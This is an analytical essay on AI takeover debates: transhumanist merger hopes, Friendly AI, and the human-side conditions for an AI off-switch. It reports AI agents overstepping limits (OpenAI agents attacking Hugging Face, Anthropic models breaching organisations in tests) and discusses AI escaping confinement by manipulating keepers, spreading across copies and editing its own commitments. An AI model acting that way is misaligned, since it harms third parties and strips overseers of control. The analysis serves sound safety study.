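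On the evidence of 2026, AI does help to improve AI, but over months and with people still involved. This is far slower than the sudden jump Berglas described, and it gives people time to notice a machine with a bad goal, though they may still misread the signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

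## What transhumanists expected, and how they answered the danger

Most transhumanists accepted the forecast that frightened Joy and Berglas, that machines would outthink people within a few decades, and many knew that this could end badly. They differed from the critics mainly in what they thought people's relationship to the machines would be by then. Ray Kurzweil, for example, thought that people would be part of the machines.

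### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil presented this idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the book that had alarmed Joy, and developed it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which is about the union of human and machine. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* he explained how the connection might work. Nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the blood vessels of the brain, would exchange wireless signals with neurons and with one another. Without surgery, they could reach neurons in many places at once. A person could then think partly with neurons and partly with software, and the software part could keep growing.

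He expected AI to emerge from many separate projects and to enter people's bodies and daily work one product at a time, so he thought humanity would never face a finished superintelligence separate from itself. He wrote that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us".

An owner wants an off-switch for a machine because it might disobey orders. If the extra intelligence belongs to the person, there is no separate machine to control, and its aims should be the person's aims. The person would no more need an off-switch for it than for their own memory. Nor would programmers have to write human values into code, which none of them knew how to do.

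Max More, the Extropian philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in his May 2000 reply to Joy, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He thought that people should absorb advances in computing as quickly and continuously as they could, through their organisations as well as their bodies, to avoid an "us-versus-them situation". He took his slogan, "embrace and extend", from the business strategy of companies such as Microsoft. The choice was unfortunate, because an Intel executive had testified in 1998 that "extinguish" was the final step in a Microsoft vice-president's version of the slogan.

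The plan depends on people merging with machines quickly enough to keep pace with AI that develops separately. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Bailey reported, Kurzweil predicted AI before 2030. But he expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" only by 2045, according to *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book. In that book, as quoted in the Human Life Review, he still uses "the Singularity" to mean people merging with AI, through virtual neurons in the cloud. On his own dates, human-level machines would exist for years alongside people who had barely begun to merge. Events have followed that order so far. The strongest AI systems of 2026 run in data centres and belong to companies, while only a small number of patients have brain implants.

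Even if people merged with machines in time, the merger might only postpone the problem of giving a machine good values. A mind that had grown a million times larger would be nearly all machine, and whether it kept the original person's values would depend on how someone designed the new part. Kurzweil himself expected a later "postbiological" era and wrote only that he hoped human values would remain influential in it.

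### Whose values?

Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, answered the claim that AI "will be us" by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to get the new intelligence first, and everyone else to get it later if the rich allowed it. People who kept all their competitive instincts might end up further apart in intelligence than people and their pets are now. He pointed out that one could also say that "we" build and control nuclear weapons, and that they therefore reflect our values. Few people would want to leave them unregulated for that reason.

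In his message about the 2006 Summit, Hibbard added that the values of some humans have already brought much misery to others. This challenges Kurzweil's central argument, because even if merging works perfectly and every enhanced mind keeps its owner's values, some owners will be cruel, greedy or indifferent to strangers. James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), made the same point from inside the movement in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007). He wanted people to enhance themselves so that they would have a chance against machine minds, but he thought superintelligent humans would need to be friendly just as much as superintelligent robots would.

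Kurzweil could reply that technology gets cheaper. Only the rich once had mobile phones, and now billions of people do. But unlike a few years' head start with a phone, a head start in intelligence might give people power over others, especially if they can use it to become cleverer still.

Kurzweil also thought that an open free market would be the best way for AI to absorb widely shared human values, since people would have to accept each new step. Hibbard found this hard to reconcile with Kurzweil and Joy's argument in the *New York Times* in October 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil evidently thought that some knowledge was too dangerous for the open market, and Hibbard considered AI more dangerous than any virus.

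Hibbard's objection shows that Kurzweil's "us" obscures a political problem, which better nanobots would not solve. It does not show that merging would lead to extinction, because people could survive in a society of enhanced rich people and ordinary poor ones, even if it were very unpleasant.

### What Kurzweil conceded

The leading optimist had a plan for stopping a machine that went wrong, at least for nanotechnology. He favoured a "broadcast architecture", in which a nanobot can copy itself only after fetching instructions from a central server. If the nanobots malfunction, the people who run the server stop sending the instructions. He also wanted defensive nanobots, like the shield that Joy had rejected.

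Kurzweil did not think such methods would work against a superior intellect, because he believed a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. In his view, nanobots can protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines can protect them from rogue nanobots, but nothing more intelligent exists to protect them from the machines. If a system is more intelligent than you and wants to destroy you, Kurzweil (2006) wrote, "there is really not much you can do about it". In *The Singularity Is Near* he had ruled out any "purely technical strategy", because a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's measures.

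"Always" is too strong, since a genius in a locked cell may have no way out. But the concession matters because it came from Kurzweil, who was not relying on an off-switch. Proof that no off-switch could work would therefore leave his optimism much as it was.

He relied instead on the values of the society from which AI would emerge. If people practised tolerance, openness and democracy, he hoped that the machines developed among them would too. He admitted that this was not foolproof but called it "the best we can do". He was right in at least one respect that AI would not be like an alien invasion, because today's language models learn largely from what people have written. But a great deal of that writing is cruel or dishonest, and a model that learns to describe kindness may not learn to act kindly.

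Hibbard thought Kurzweil had given up too soon. He argued that a greater intelligence would get around safeguards only if it wanted to, so engineers should design it not to want to. Others might still build machines that ignored the rules, and he hoped well-behaved AIs would help detect and eliminate those machines. This resembles Kurzweil's plan for nanotechnology, except that Hibbard's defenders are AIs whose loyalty depends on their goals.

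### Gradual change

Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy notes that Hillis was replying specifically to the idea of merging with robots. Hillis was at peace with that idea, and Kurzweil had quoted him as saying that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". His answer to Joy was a claim about psychology, and probably a true one, but getting used to change would not protect people from a machine whose badly chosen goal led it to kill them.

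Gradual change can also be an argument for safety. If each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, the early mistakes will be small, and people can correct them before taking the next step. Kurzweil's favourite evidence was the computer virus, a self-copying program that had not existed a few decades earlier. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks. Instead, programmers kept improving their defences, with little regulation, and the damage stayed small compared with the benefits of computers.

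Hughes gave a less comforting example, the Storm worm, which had spread to as many as two million machines by the week of the 2007 Summit. When researchers repeatedly tried to download it for study, the infected machines flooded the researchers' systems with traffic. The director of security at an IBM division said he had never seen an automated response like it. Hughes had looked for computer-security experts who were thinking about threats from future AI, and found very few.

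The Storm worm had largely faded by the end of 2008, so Kurzweil was right about the outcome. But a worm doesn't get smarter unless its programmers improve it, and the defenders could study Storm at their own pace. The evidence in 2026 also fits a gradual change better than a sudden one.

Joy wrote that small, individually sensible advances add up to great power and great danger. Kurzweil agreed that the transformation would come in hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, and took this as a reason it was inevitable. But he also wanted the market to test every step. If each step looks harmless, customers have no reason to refuse any of them, so their freedom to refuse is not much of a safeguard.

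### Benefits against risk

The optimists thought the Singularity might end most of the suffering in the world. At the 2007 Summit, Peter Voss asked the audience to imagine AIs equivalent to 100,000 PhD scientists working day and night on ageing and life extension. Kurzweil recalled that two centuries earlier, women in Sweden, the country with the best record, could expect to live about 35 years, whereas women in Japan in his own day could expect to live almost 85. He credited technology with much of the difference and saw no reason for life expectancy to stop rising.

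More made the moral case most forcefully. He wrote that he too worried about human extinction, but he saw it happening every day, one person at a time, through ageing and death, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He thought people would one day be horrified by how calmly their ancestors had accepted it. Crowds protested against genetically modified crops, but nobody marched for faster research into ageing. In More's view, a delay that seemed cautious to Joy would make people complicit in the deaths of everyone the new technologies could have saved.

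Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal had argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. Similarly, if giving up dangerous technologies requires little sacrifice and greatly lowers the chance of extinction, people should obviously give them up. More rejected both premises because he thought the sacrifice would be enormous and the chance that the whole world would hold back was practically zero.

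A rough calculation shows how much depends on his second point. When More was writing, about 50 million of the world's six billion people died each year. Suppose that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, which is very generous to his side. A ten-year delay would then mean 500 million deaths, or about 8% of the people alive, while extinction would kill everyone. So the delay would save more living people than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept the delay for a much smaller reduction.

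More would reply that a delay would not lower the risk, and might raise it by leaving the technology to less careful people. Whether a delay would lower the risk is a factual question. The number of deaths from disease is a strong reason to hurry only if hurrying is not much more dangerous than waiting.

Part of the disagreement was about values. More thought that Joy put safety, stability and caution first, whereas More himself valued the relief of suffering, the search for knowledge, and the drive to overcome human limits. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome while the cautious ask how man may be preserved. A person may risk their own life for such ideals, but an unfriendly superintelligence would also kill people who do not share them and never agreed to the risk. Even if survival is not enough,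 the other things More valued depend on it, unless the machines that replace people pursue those things for them.

More wanted people to think harder about how to limit a runaway superintelligence, and he hoped they would use technology to refine their own emotions so that power would corrupt them less. Hughes was harsher about fellow enthusiasts, saying that when he pressed singularitarians, they would admit that the Singularity could be a catastrophe but still want to go full speed ahead. He blamed this on a bias he recognised from the history of religion, the belief that a coming upheaval must end in paradise, and mocked it as "the techno-rapture of the nerds".

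In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, the scholars of religion Geraci and Robinson (2019) trace the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions to Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world, in which people escape the mortal body for a glorious new one. A resemblance to religion does not make a forecast false, but it is a reason to check whether the forecaster has a better argument for the happy ending than for the upheaval. Kurzweil himself said he had no foolproof argument for the happy ending.

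### A warning from inside the movement

Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) established the standard vocabulary for discussing the risk of catastrophe. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, a subjective judgment like the estimates Joy had cited.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, which explains how he could be so worried and remain a transhumanist. That loss could happen without anyone dying, for example if a world government permanently froze technology. Joy and McKibben thought people would be safe if they stopped in time, but Bostrom counted stopping forever as an existential disaster too.

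In a note to the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom wrote that extinction risks make ordinary risk management unworkable. People usually learn to handle a danger by trial and error, as when they build safer ships after earlier ones sink. No one would survive extinction to learn from it, so the precautions have to work the first time.

Only survivors can look back on a safe century, and surviving a danger does not show that there was none. This undercuts much of the optimists' evidence. Bailey argued in his report on the 2007 Summit that as human power had grown, people had become richer, freer and less violent. Kurzweil pointed out that President Kennedy had reportedly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent, and that no such war had followed. He agreed with Bostrom that trial and error could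 not deal with existential risks. Yet he left AI largely to the market, which relies on trial and error, since customers usually learn that a product is bad by being harmed by it.

Some transhumanists disliked Bostrom's idea of existential risk. An article published by the IEET called it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats radical change as a threat rather than an opportunity. The article also argued that a disaster was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on Bostrom's paper, objects that his definition excludes events that cause suffering across the whole planet but that humanity survives. These are fair complaints about what deserves attention, but they don't show that an existential disaster is unlikely.

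### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky started from roughly what Kurzweil had conceded, that people cannot hold a greater intelligence against its will. He concluded that they had better make sure its will is good. He set out a research programme for this, called Friendly AI, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and pursued it at the Singularity Institute. He wanted to design a machine that would still care about people after it had rewritten itself many times.

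Yudkowsky criticised what he called the adversarial attitude, in which engineers assume that the machine will rebel and concentrate on ways to stop it. Their safeguards fail if the machine finds a single way around them that the engineers missed. Safeguards also tend to disappear during self-improvement, because a machine writing its successor has no reason to copy a rule that it does not care about and that only gets in its way.

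A goal should be more durable, because the machine uses it to decide which changes to make. Yudkowsky liked to illustrate this with Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can see that the pill would lead to deaths. In the same way, a machine that cared about people would not choose to become one that didn't. Yudkowsky still recommended safeguards, such as a pause if the machine began improving too fast, but mainly to protect against his own mistakes.

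But a machine would protect a bad goal as carefully as a good one, and nobody could count on being able to repair the machine later. Yudkowsky therefore demanded "zero nonrecoverable errors" in the first design, a standard that programmers seldom meet even in ordinary software.

Choosing the goal is also hard. At the 2007 Summit Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the values the ancient Greeks would have given their AIs. Such machines might have blocked the abolition of slavery and rights for women. He therefore did not want AI to lock in the morality of his own time. In 2004 he had proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. This avoids locking in the values of one era, but the machine must predict those wishes correctly, and people's wishes may not converge.

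In 2001 Hibbard proposed a simpler approach, in which machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and would value it above all else. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard's website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists his 2003 and 2005 critiques of the institute's plans and a 2012 note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. The two men agreed that safety depended on the machine's goals. But Hibbard also wanted democratic control, and in his 2006 message he accused the institute of intending to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react, though he thought this very unlikely to happen.

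### Would a friendly machine stay friendly?

Berglas called Friendly AI wishful thinking, both because of the force of evolution and because friendliness has "simply nothing in it for the AI." He also argued that no one would be able to understand what such a machine was thinking.

This reply wrongly assumes that the machine has a private interest, separate from its goals, which those goals must serve. Berglas's own remarks about his daughters show why this need not be so. He knew that his love for them was a product of evolution, but it was still real to him, and he would do anything for them without asking what was in it for him. A programmer would have to give the machine something similar. The lack of a reward would be an obstacle only if friendly machines had to compete with ruthless ones.

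Berglas's paper contains a better objection, which he didn't develop. In an imaginary interview, the computer HAL from the film *2001* says it edits its own emotions by using its previous state to judge whether the next one would be an improvement. Yudkowsky hoped this same process would preserve a good goal. But HAL also reports that it found 10,345 errors in its program when it first reviewed its code, and then another 234 that the earlier errors had prevented it from finding. A mistake in the machine's values could go undetected in the same way, because the machine would use the faulty values to check themselves.

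Hughes raised a related worry, that motivations can drift. He illustrated it with a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" that it won't kill anyone, and then slips away to edit the entry. He noted that people also learn to override their moral intuitions, as soldiers do in training. Gandhi's pill answers part of this worry, because being able to change one's values doesn't make one want to. The robot's fault is different, because it promised to obey a page that it could rewrite. Designers would therefore have to tie a machine's goal to people's actual welfare rather than to a record of it that the machine can alter.

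Berglas was equally doubtful about a compromise that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2007, a chain of AIs in which each was slightly more intelligent than the one before. People would control the first, the first would control the second, and so on up to a superintelligence that no human could understand. Berglas thought it very unlikely that a weaker machine could control a stronger one even once, let alone many times in a row. Even if each link held with a probability of 95% and the links failed independently, a chain of twenty links would hold only about 36% of the time.

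None of these objections proves that Friendly AI is impossible, but no one had shown how to build it. Berglas saw no reason to stop the research. He wanted to limit computer hardware to give the researchers more time.

### Ten positions compared

The ten writers below agreed most about whether smarter machines were coming. The entry on McKibben's remedy is based on the account of Hibbard, who opposed him.

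| Writer | Is it likely? | Is it desirable? | Can people prevent it? | What should they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Yes, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Possibly, but it could mean extinction | No, because competition is too strong | Try to shape how it begins, partly by enhancing people |
| Kurzweil | Yes, by 2045 | Yes | Only through a worldwide tyranny, and probably not even then | Merge with the machines and spread good values |
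| More | Smarter machines are coming, though AI seems to keep receding | Yes, if people absorb the machines | No | Speed up progress and build defences |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Only if the first superintelligence is friendly | Not reliably | Solve Friendly AI first |
| Bostrom | It may well happen | Yes, if the machine has good goals | Probably not, but people can influence which technologies come first | Develop protective technologies before dangerous ones |
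| Hughes | Very likely within fifty years of 2007 | A good Singularity is possible | Perhaps in part | Enhance people, license dangerous abilities and consider some bans |
| Hibbard | Yes | Yes, under democratic control | A total ban is politically impossible | Regulate AI and design it not to want to harm people |
| Joy | Intelligent robots may be possible by 2030 | No, the danger is too great | Yes, if people agree to hold back | Give up the most dangerous technologies |
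| McKibben | A real prospect | No | Yes, people can decide that they have enough | Ban the radical new technologies |
| Berglas | Probably, though it might never happen | No | People might delay it by decades or centuries | Outlaw faster computer chips |

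## What an off-switch needs, and why people might be unable to use it

Joy wanted people to stop before they built a dangerous machine, Yudkowsky wanted them to build one that cared about people, and Kurzweil wanted them to merge with it. Most people who first hear of the danger have a simpler idea, which is to switch the machine off if it misbehaves. An off-switch is any means of stopping a running machine, such as a plug in the wall or a command that cancels a program's passwords.

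A machine might have its own reasons to prevent people from switching it off. But people can also fail to switch off a machine that doesn't resist, and several early writers expected them to fail.

### Turing and Wiener on stopping machines

Alan Turing mentioned the idea of an off-switch in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a radio talk that the BBC first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. He said that even if they could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought that if this danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

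So Turing was not proposing a safeguard, and he did not ask what could go wrong with one. Oxford University Press (2018) reads the passage as satire on people who dreaded intelligent machines. But he was probably not only joking, because he also said the danger could certainly cause anxiety.

Turing's wording implies that people would know which moments were strategic. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that they might not. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was answering a popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could clearly beat the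 person who had programmed it. The programmer might eventually work out how it had won, but only after the game was over.

Wiener's main point was that people need information to control a machine, as well as a way to turn it off. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, a disease that can leave the muscles sound but stops the brain from receiving signals about their position. The patient is strong enough to stand but still falls over. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

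He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unwanted bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine isn't clever and its switch works the whole time, but the owner doesn't use it because for months the overproduction looks like success.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Yudkowsky reached much the same conclusion about superintelligence about forty years later.

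### Who asked for a switch?

Clear demands from the 2000s that intelligent machines have an off-switch are surprisingly hard to find. Writers of that decade mostly raised the idea as a sceptic's objection. Berglas, for instance, discussed it under the heading "But We Could Just Turn It Off", and replied that this was harder than it sounded. Kurzweil's server for nanobots and Yudkowsky's pause for a machine that improved too quickly were off-switches of a kind, but neither man relied on them to contain a superior intellect.

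A South Korean government plan of 2007 came closer to a demand. Cook reported in *South Korea to be leader in robot ethics* that officials expected every household to have a robot by some time between 2015 and 2020 and wanted to set ground rules early. They listed human control over robots among the key issues, along with protecting the data that robots collect and preventing the illegal use of robots. Human control was a broader aim than an off-switch, and the officials were worried about household robots. A spokesman gave the example of people who might treat androids as wives.

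Explicit proposals came later. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered work at Google's DeepMind. Shermer (2017), a sceptic about extraordinary claims, cited the same work as a reason not to worry. He also quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who had asked whether humans wouldn't notice a takeover and turn the computers off.

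Earlier writers probably didn't discuss an off-switch because optimists saw no need for one and pessimists doubted it would work. The machines it would have controlled also didn't exist yet.

Schmidt's question assumes that people would notice, and that the people who noticed would be able to act. In fact an off-switch has four conditions on the human side:

1. Somebody notices the danger while there is still time to stop it.
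2. They can reach every copy of the machine, or whatever the copies need in order to run.
3. They have the authority to stop it, or can quickly persuade someone who has.
4. They can bear the cost of stopping.

People need all four at once. A company that spots the danger immediately and owns all the hardware still has no usable switch if thousands of hospital patients would die without the machine.

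### Noticing in time

An off-switch is useful only if people can notice the danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the machine does irreversible harm. In his warning about speed, Vinge imagined a machine that was no cleverer than a person but thought a million times faster. If its keepers took ten minutes to react, the machine would have had the equivalent of about 19 years to think.

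Much smaller gaps in speed would also matter. The table shows how much thinking time a machine gains during some ordinary human delays.

| Human delay | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One second | Under two minutes | About 12 days |
| Ten minutes | About 17 hours | About 19 years |
| A weekend | Over six months | About 5,500 years |

Vinge offered the million only as an example, and a chip's clock speed is weak evidence for it. In Berglas's comparison, neurons fire roughly 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer performs several billion operations in the same time. But the brain's 100 billion or so neurons all work at once, and a conventional processor can handle only a few dozen bytes at a time, so it may need billions of operations to do what the brain does in one step. Today's language models write perhaps a hundred times as fast as a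 good typist, which is much closer to the middle column of the table than to the last one.

Fast thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. A machine with 19 years to plan still has to wait for a delivery van, a laboratory culture or a reply from a person. The speed gap matters most when the machine can do its damage entirely inside computers, and least when it needs people or factories.

One remedy is to have an automatic device cut the power without waiting for a person, as a fuse does. A fuse is quick because it responds to one simple condition, too much current. Engineers can build the equivalent for any danger they can describe in advance, but Wiener worried about strategies that nobody had foreseen.

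A failure at the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 illustrates his point about information. The firm started up faulty software that flooded the stock market with orders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, later found that the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before trading opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, the staff misread the cause and made things worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The program had no intelligence and wasn't resisting anyone, and the staff had access to the machines, but they did not know what to turn off.

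### Confinement and built-in rules

An off-switch would be less urgent if people could keep the machine where it could do no harm. Eric Drexler, whose writing about replicators had frightened Joy, agreed that superhuman machines were coming, but he thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them, and then examining what they produced.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over years of their own time, they would come up with advice that seemed helpful and would incidentally set them free. The weak point is the keepers' trust, because they built the machine to use its advice and cannot fully check advice that reaches them in seconds but took the machine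 years of its own time to work out.

This is a serious problem, but "intrinsically" is too strong, because the keepers also control when the machine runs. They could run it for one second, which would give it about 12 days of thought, and then halt it while a committee spent a month on the result. The machine doesn't think while it is halted, so the keepers can remove its million-fold speed advantage whenever they want. Vinge's example works only if they leave the machine running while they decide.

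Vinge also doubted how much speed alone could achieve. He called a human-level mind that runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of living would give a dog any human insight. A prisoner who thinks faster but no more deeply than the guards may spend the 19 years without finding a way out. Vinge thought a "strongly" superhuman machine, one that was better as well as faster, would differ. Halting it between messages would still limit how much it thought, but its keepers might not understand even a short message well enough to know whether it was safe.

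Careful teams also have to compete with less careful ones. A team that halts its machine for a month after every second of work will get less from it than a team that lets its machine run continuously. Berglas thought the machine would manipulate its keepers, but added that even if "some enormous act of will" kept the first one confined, less disciplined teams would soon build others that escaped.

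Vinge thought competition would also undermine built-in rules like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which forbid them to harm people. In his view, any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Wiener had seen a similar conflict in slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suspected that many clever Greek slaves had ended up directing their duller Roman masters.

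How much the rules reduce a machine's value depends on what they forbid. Companies already train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, such as for help making poison, and people still buy them because few customers want that help. Some restrictions make a product more valuable, as good brakes do for a car. Vinge is more convincing about rules that would slow the machine down at the work it was built for, such as requiring a person to approve every step, but those rules would also give people time to notice a mistake.

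### Reaching every copy

A switch that stops one computer is little use against a program running on many. In Berglas's imaginary conversation with HAL, the interviewer asks whether HAL fears death. HAL explains that it runs on all the machines of its series and radios its new memories back to Earth, so losing one spaceship would not kill it.

Berglas's real-world example was the botnet, a network of computers that criminals control without their owners' knowledge. Ordinary botnets are hard to eliminate because they have no single location, and owners may never suspect that their computers belong to one. He asked readers to imagine trying to control a truly intelligent botnet, which could not be shot like a robot in a Hollywood film.

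Berglas's own figures suggest that the hardware was nearly sufficient. He reasoned that ordinary computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and that understanding speech takes up well over 0.01% of the human brain. A machine ten thousand times as powerful as a desktop computer would then at least match the whole brain. On that estimate, the two million machines that the Storm worm had reportedly infected by 2007 had the combined power of 200 brains.

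Berglas admitted that his estimate is very rough. It also adds up the machines without accounting for how slowly home computers exchange data. A program that had to pass information constantly between thousands of them would spend most of its time waiting. The most capable AI models of 2026 run on specialised chips that sit close together in large data centres. A stolen copy would need similar equipment, so there are far fewer places to look for it than Berglas feared. But some developers publish smaller models for anyone to download, and no one can recall the copies afterwards.

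If people can't find every copy, they may still be able to cut off something that all the copies need. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that does this, the Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This may work well inside a company that issues all the credentials, but it offers little protection against an agent that has found other credentials or that somebody is running elsewhere.

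Axios also reports a more ambitious proposal from 2024, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Machines usually keep going until somebody stops them, but a copy on licensed chips would stop by itself if nobody renewed the licence, so the authorities would not have to know where it was. However, chips that manufacturers had already sold would still work without a licence.

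### Authority to stop it

People who notice a danger often lack the authority to act on it. Berglas cited *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 television story in which an intelligent computer begins to design missiles for the military. Its creator wants to turn it off but isn't allowed to. Berglas thought the same would happen outside fiction, because nobody can simply turn off a computer that belongs to another company or government. He added that some of the people who developed the atomic bomb had tried to stop it and failed. In July 1945, seventy scientists on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan under the conditions of the time, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

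Schmidt asked whether "humans" would turn the computers off, but the people who want a machine stopped may not be the ones who control it. If a country's military relies on the machine, foreigners who think it is dangerous can only ask for it to be stopped, threaten the country or attack it. The generals in charge of the machine may suspect that the foreigners' warning is a trick to disarm them.

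In *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield treated the switch as a problem of governance. She told an audience of AI safety researchers that they had thought deeply about the technical obstacles to turning machines off. Her own proposal concerned institutions, because a shutdown command is useful only if someone has the right to give it.

Giving somebody that right is also dangerous. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all of the country's internet access for five days to try to put down mass protests. Whoever issued licences for AI chips could likewise use that power against a business rival, a critic or another country. Companies and governments that fear this will try to keep their machines beyond the reach of any shared off-switch, even if they agree that a runaway AI would be a disaster.

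### The cost of stopping

The argument that people might be unable to stop the machines without doing themselves too much harm comes from the passage in Kurzweil's book by Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's bombings and felt that he could easily have been the next target. He took up the argument anyway because he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer it.

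It goes as follows:

1. Machines come to make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more of them.
2. Society grows more complicated, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running.
3. The machines are then in effective control, although they never seized power and nobody decided to give it to them.
4. People cannot turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

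These steps don't require machines to be hostile or even to want anything, and the machines could arrive slowly, without an intelligence explosion. Joy saw the scenario as a case of unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics. Doctors wrote prescriptions that each seemed sensible at the time, but together they led to more dangerous, resistant bacteria.

Dependence causes trouble well before it becomes suicidal. Suppose that the operators of a machine think there is a probability *p* that it is about to cause a disaster, that the disaster would do damage *L*, and that stopping the machine would cost *C*. They should stop it if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

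*p* > *C* / *L*

If stopping the machine would do a thousandth as much harm as the disaster, people should stop it once they think the disaster is just over 0.1% likely. If stopping would do half as much harm, they should wait until they think the disaster is more likely than not. In Kaczynski's case the two harms are about equal, so only certainty would justify stopping. The more people depend on a machine, then, the stronger the evidence they need to justify stopping it, and Wiener had given reasons to think that the evidence would come late.

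The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people keep no fallback. Hospitals depend on electricity, but they also have generators. A society that kept older machines in working order and trained people to take over could switch off the new ones with tolerable disruption. It could also spread its dependence over several unrelated systems, so that it never had to stop them all at once.

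Still, fallbacks cost money every year and seem useless until somebody needs them. To save money, the US Coast Guard shut down Loran-C in 2010, a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships had used for navigation, although experts had recommended upgrading it as a backup for GPS. People also lose skills they don't practise. The loss of a fallback isn't inevitable, but Kaczynski's assumption describes what tends to happen when nobody tries to prevent it.

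A second difficulty is that his last step has long been true. If everybody turned off every tractor, pump and power station tomorrow, a large part of humanity would die. Few people conclude from this that tractors are in control, because farmers understand them and can steer or repair them. Dependence becomes a loss of control only when people can no longer correct the machines while they are running. The second step is therefore the important one, and it is much less certain than the fourth, because people might use some of the same machines to explain the decisions of the others.

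Nick Bostrom later said in a TED talk, reported in the International Business Times' *AI expert Nick Bostrom*, that shutting a machine off is not easy if people have grown dependent on it, and asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" The Egyptian shutdown is a partial answer, since it showed that a government could shut off the internet in its own country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) put the direct cost of the five days at $90 million or more, which was a lot of money for Egypt but did not amount to suicide. A worldwide shutdown would cost far more, and no one has the authority to order it.

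### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 people had to stop AI agents that were doing real damage. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI didn't discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, and then moved to contain them.

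That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. In the meantime, the people who could turn off the agents did not know that they should, and those who knew about the attack had no way to do it. Humans did notice and act, as Schmidt had said they would, but only after the damage was done, as Wiener had predicted. This happened even though the agents were far less than a million times faster than their owners.

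Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic may have known about the breaches well before it disclosed them, so these dates don't prove that it took three months to notice.

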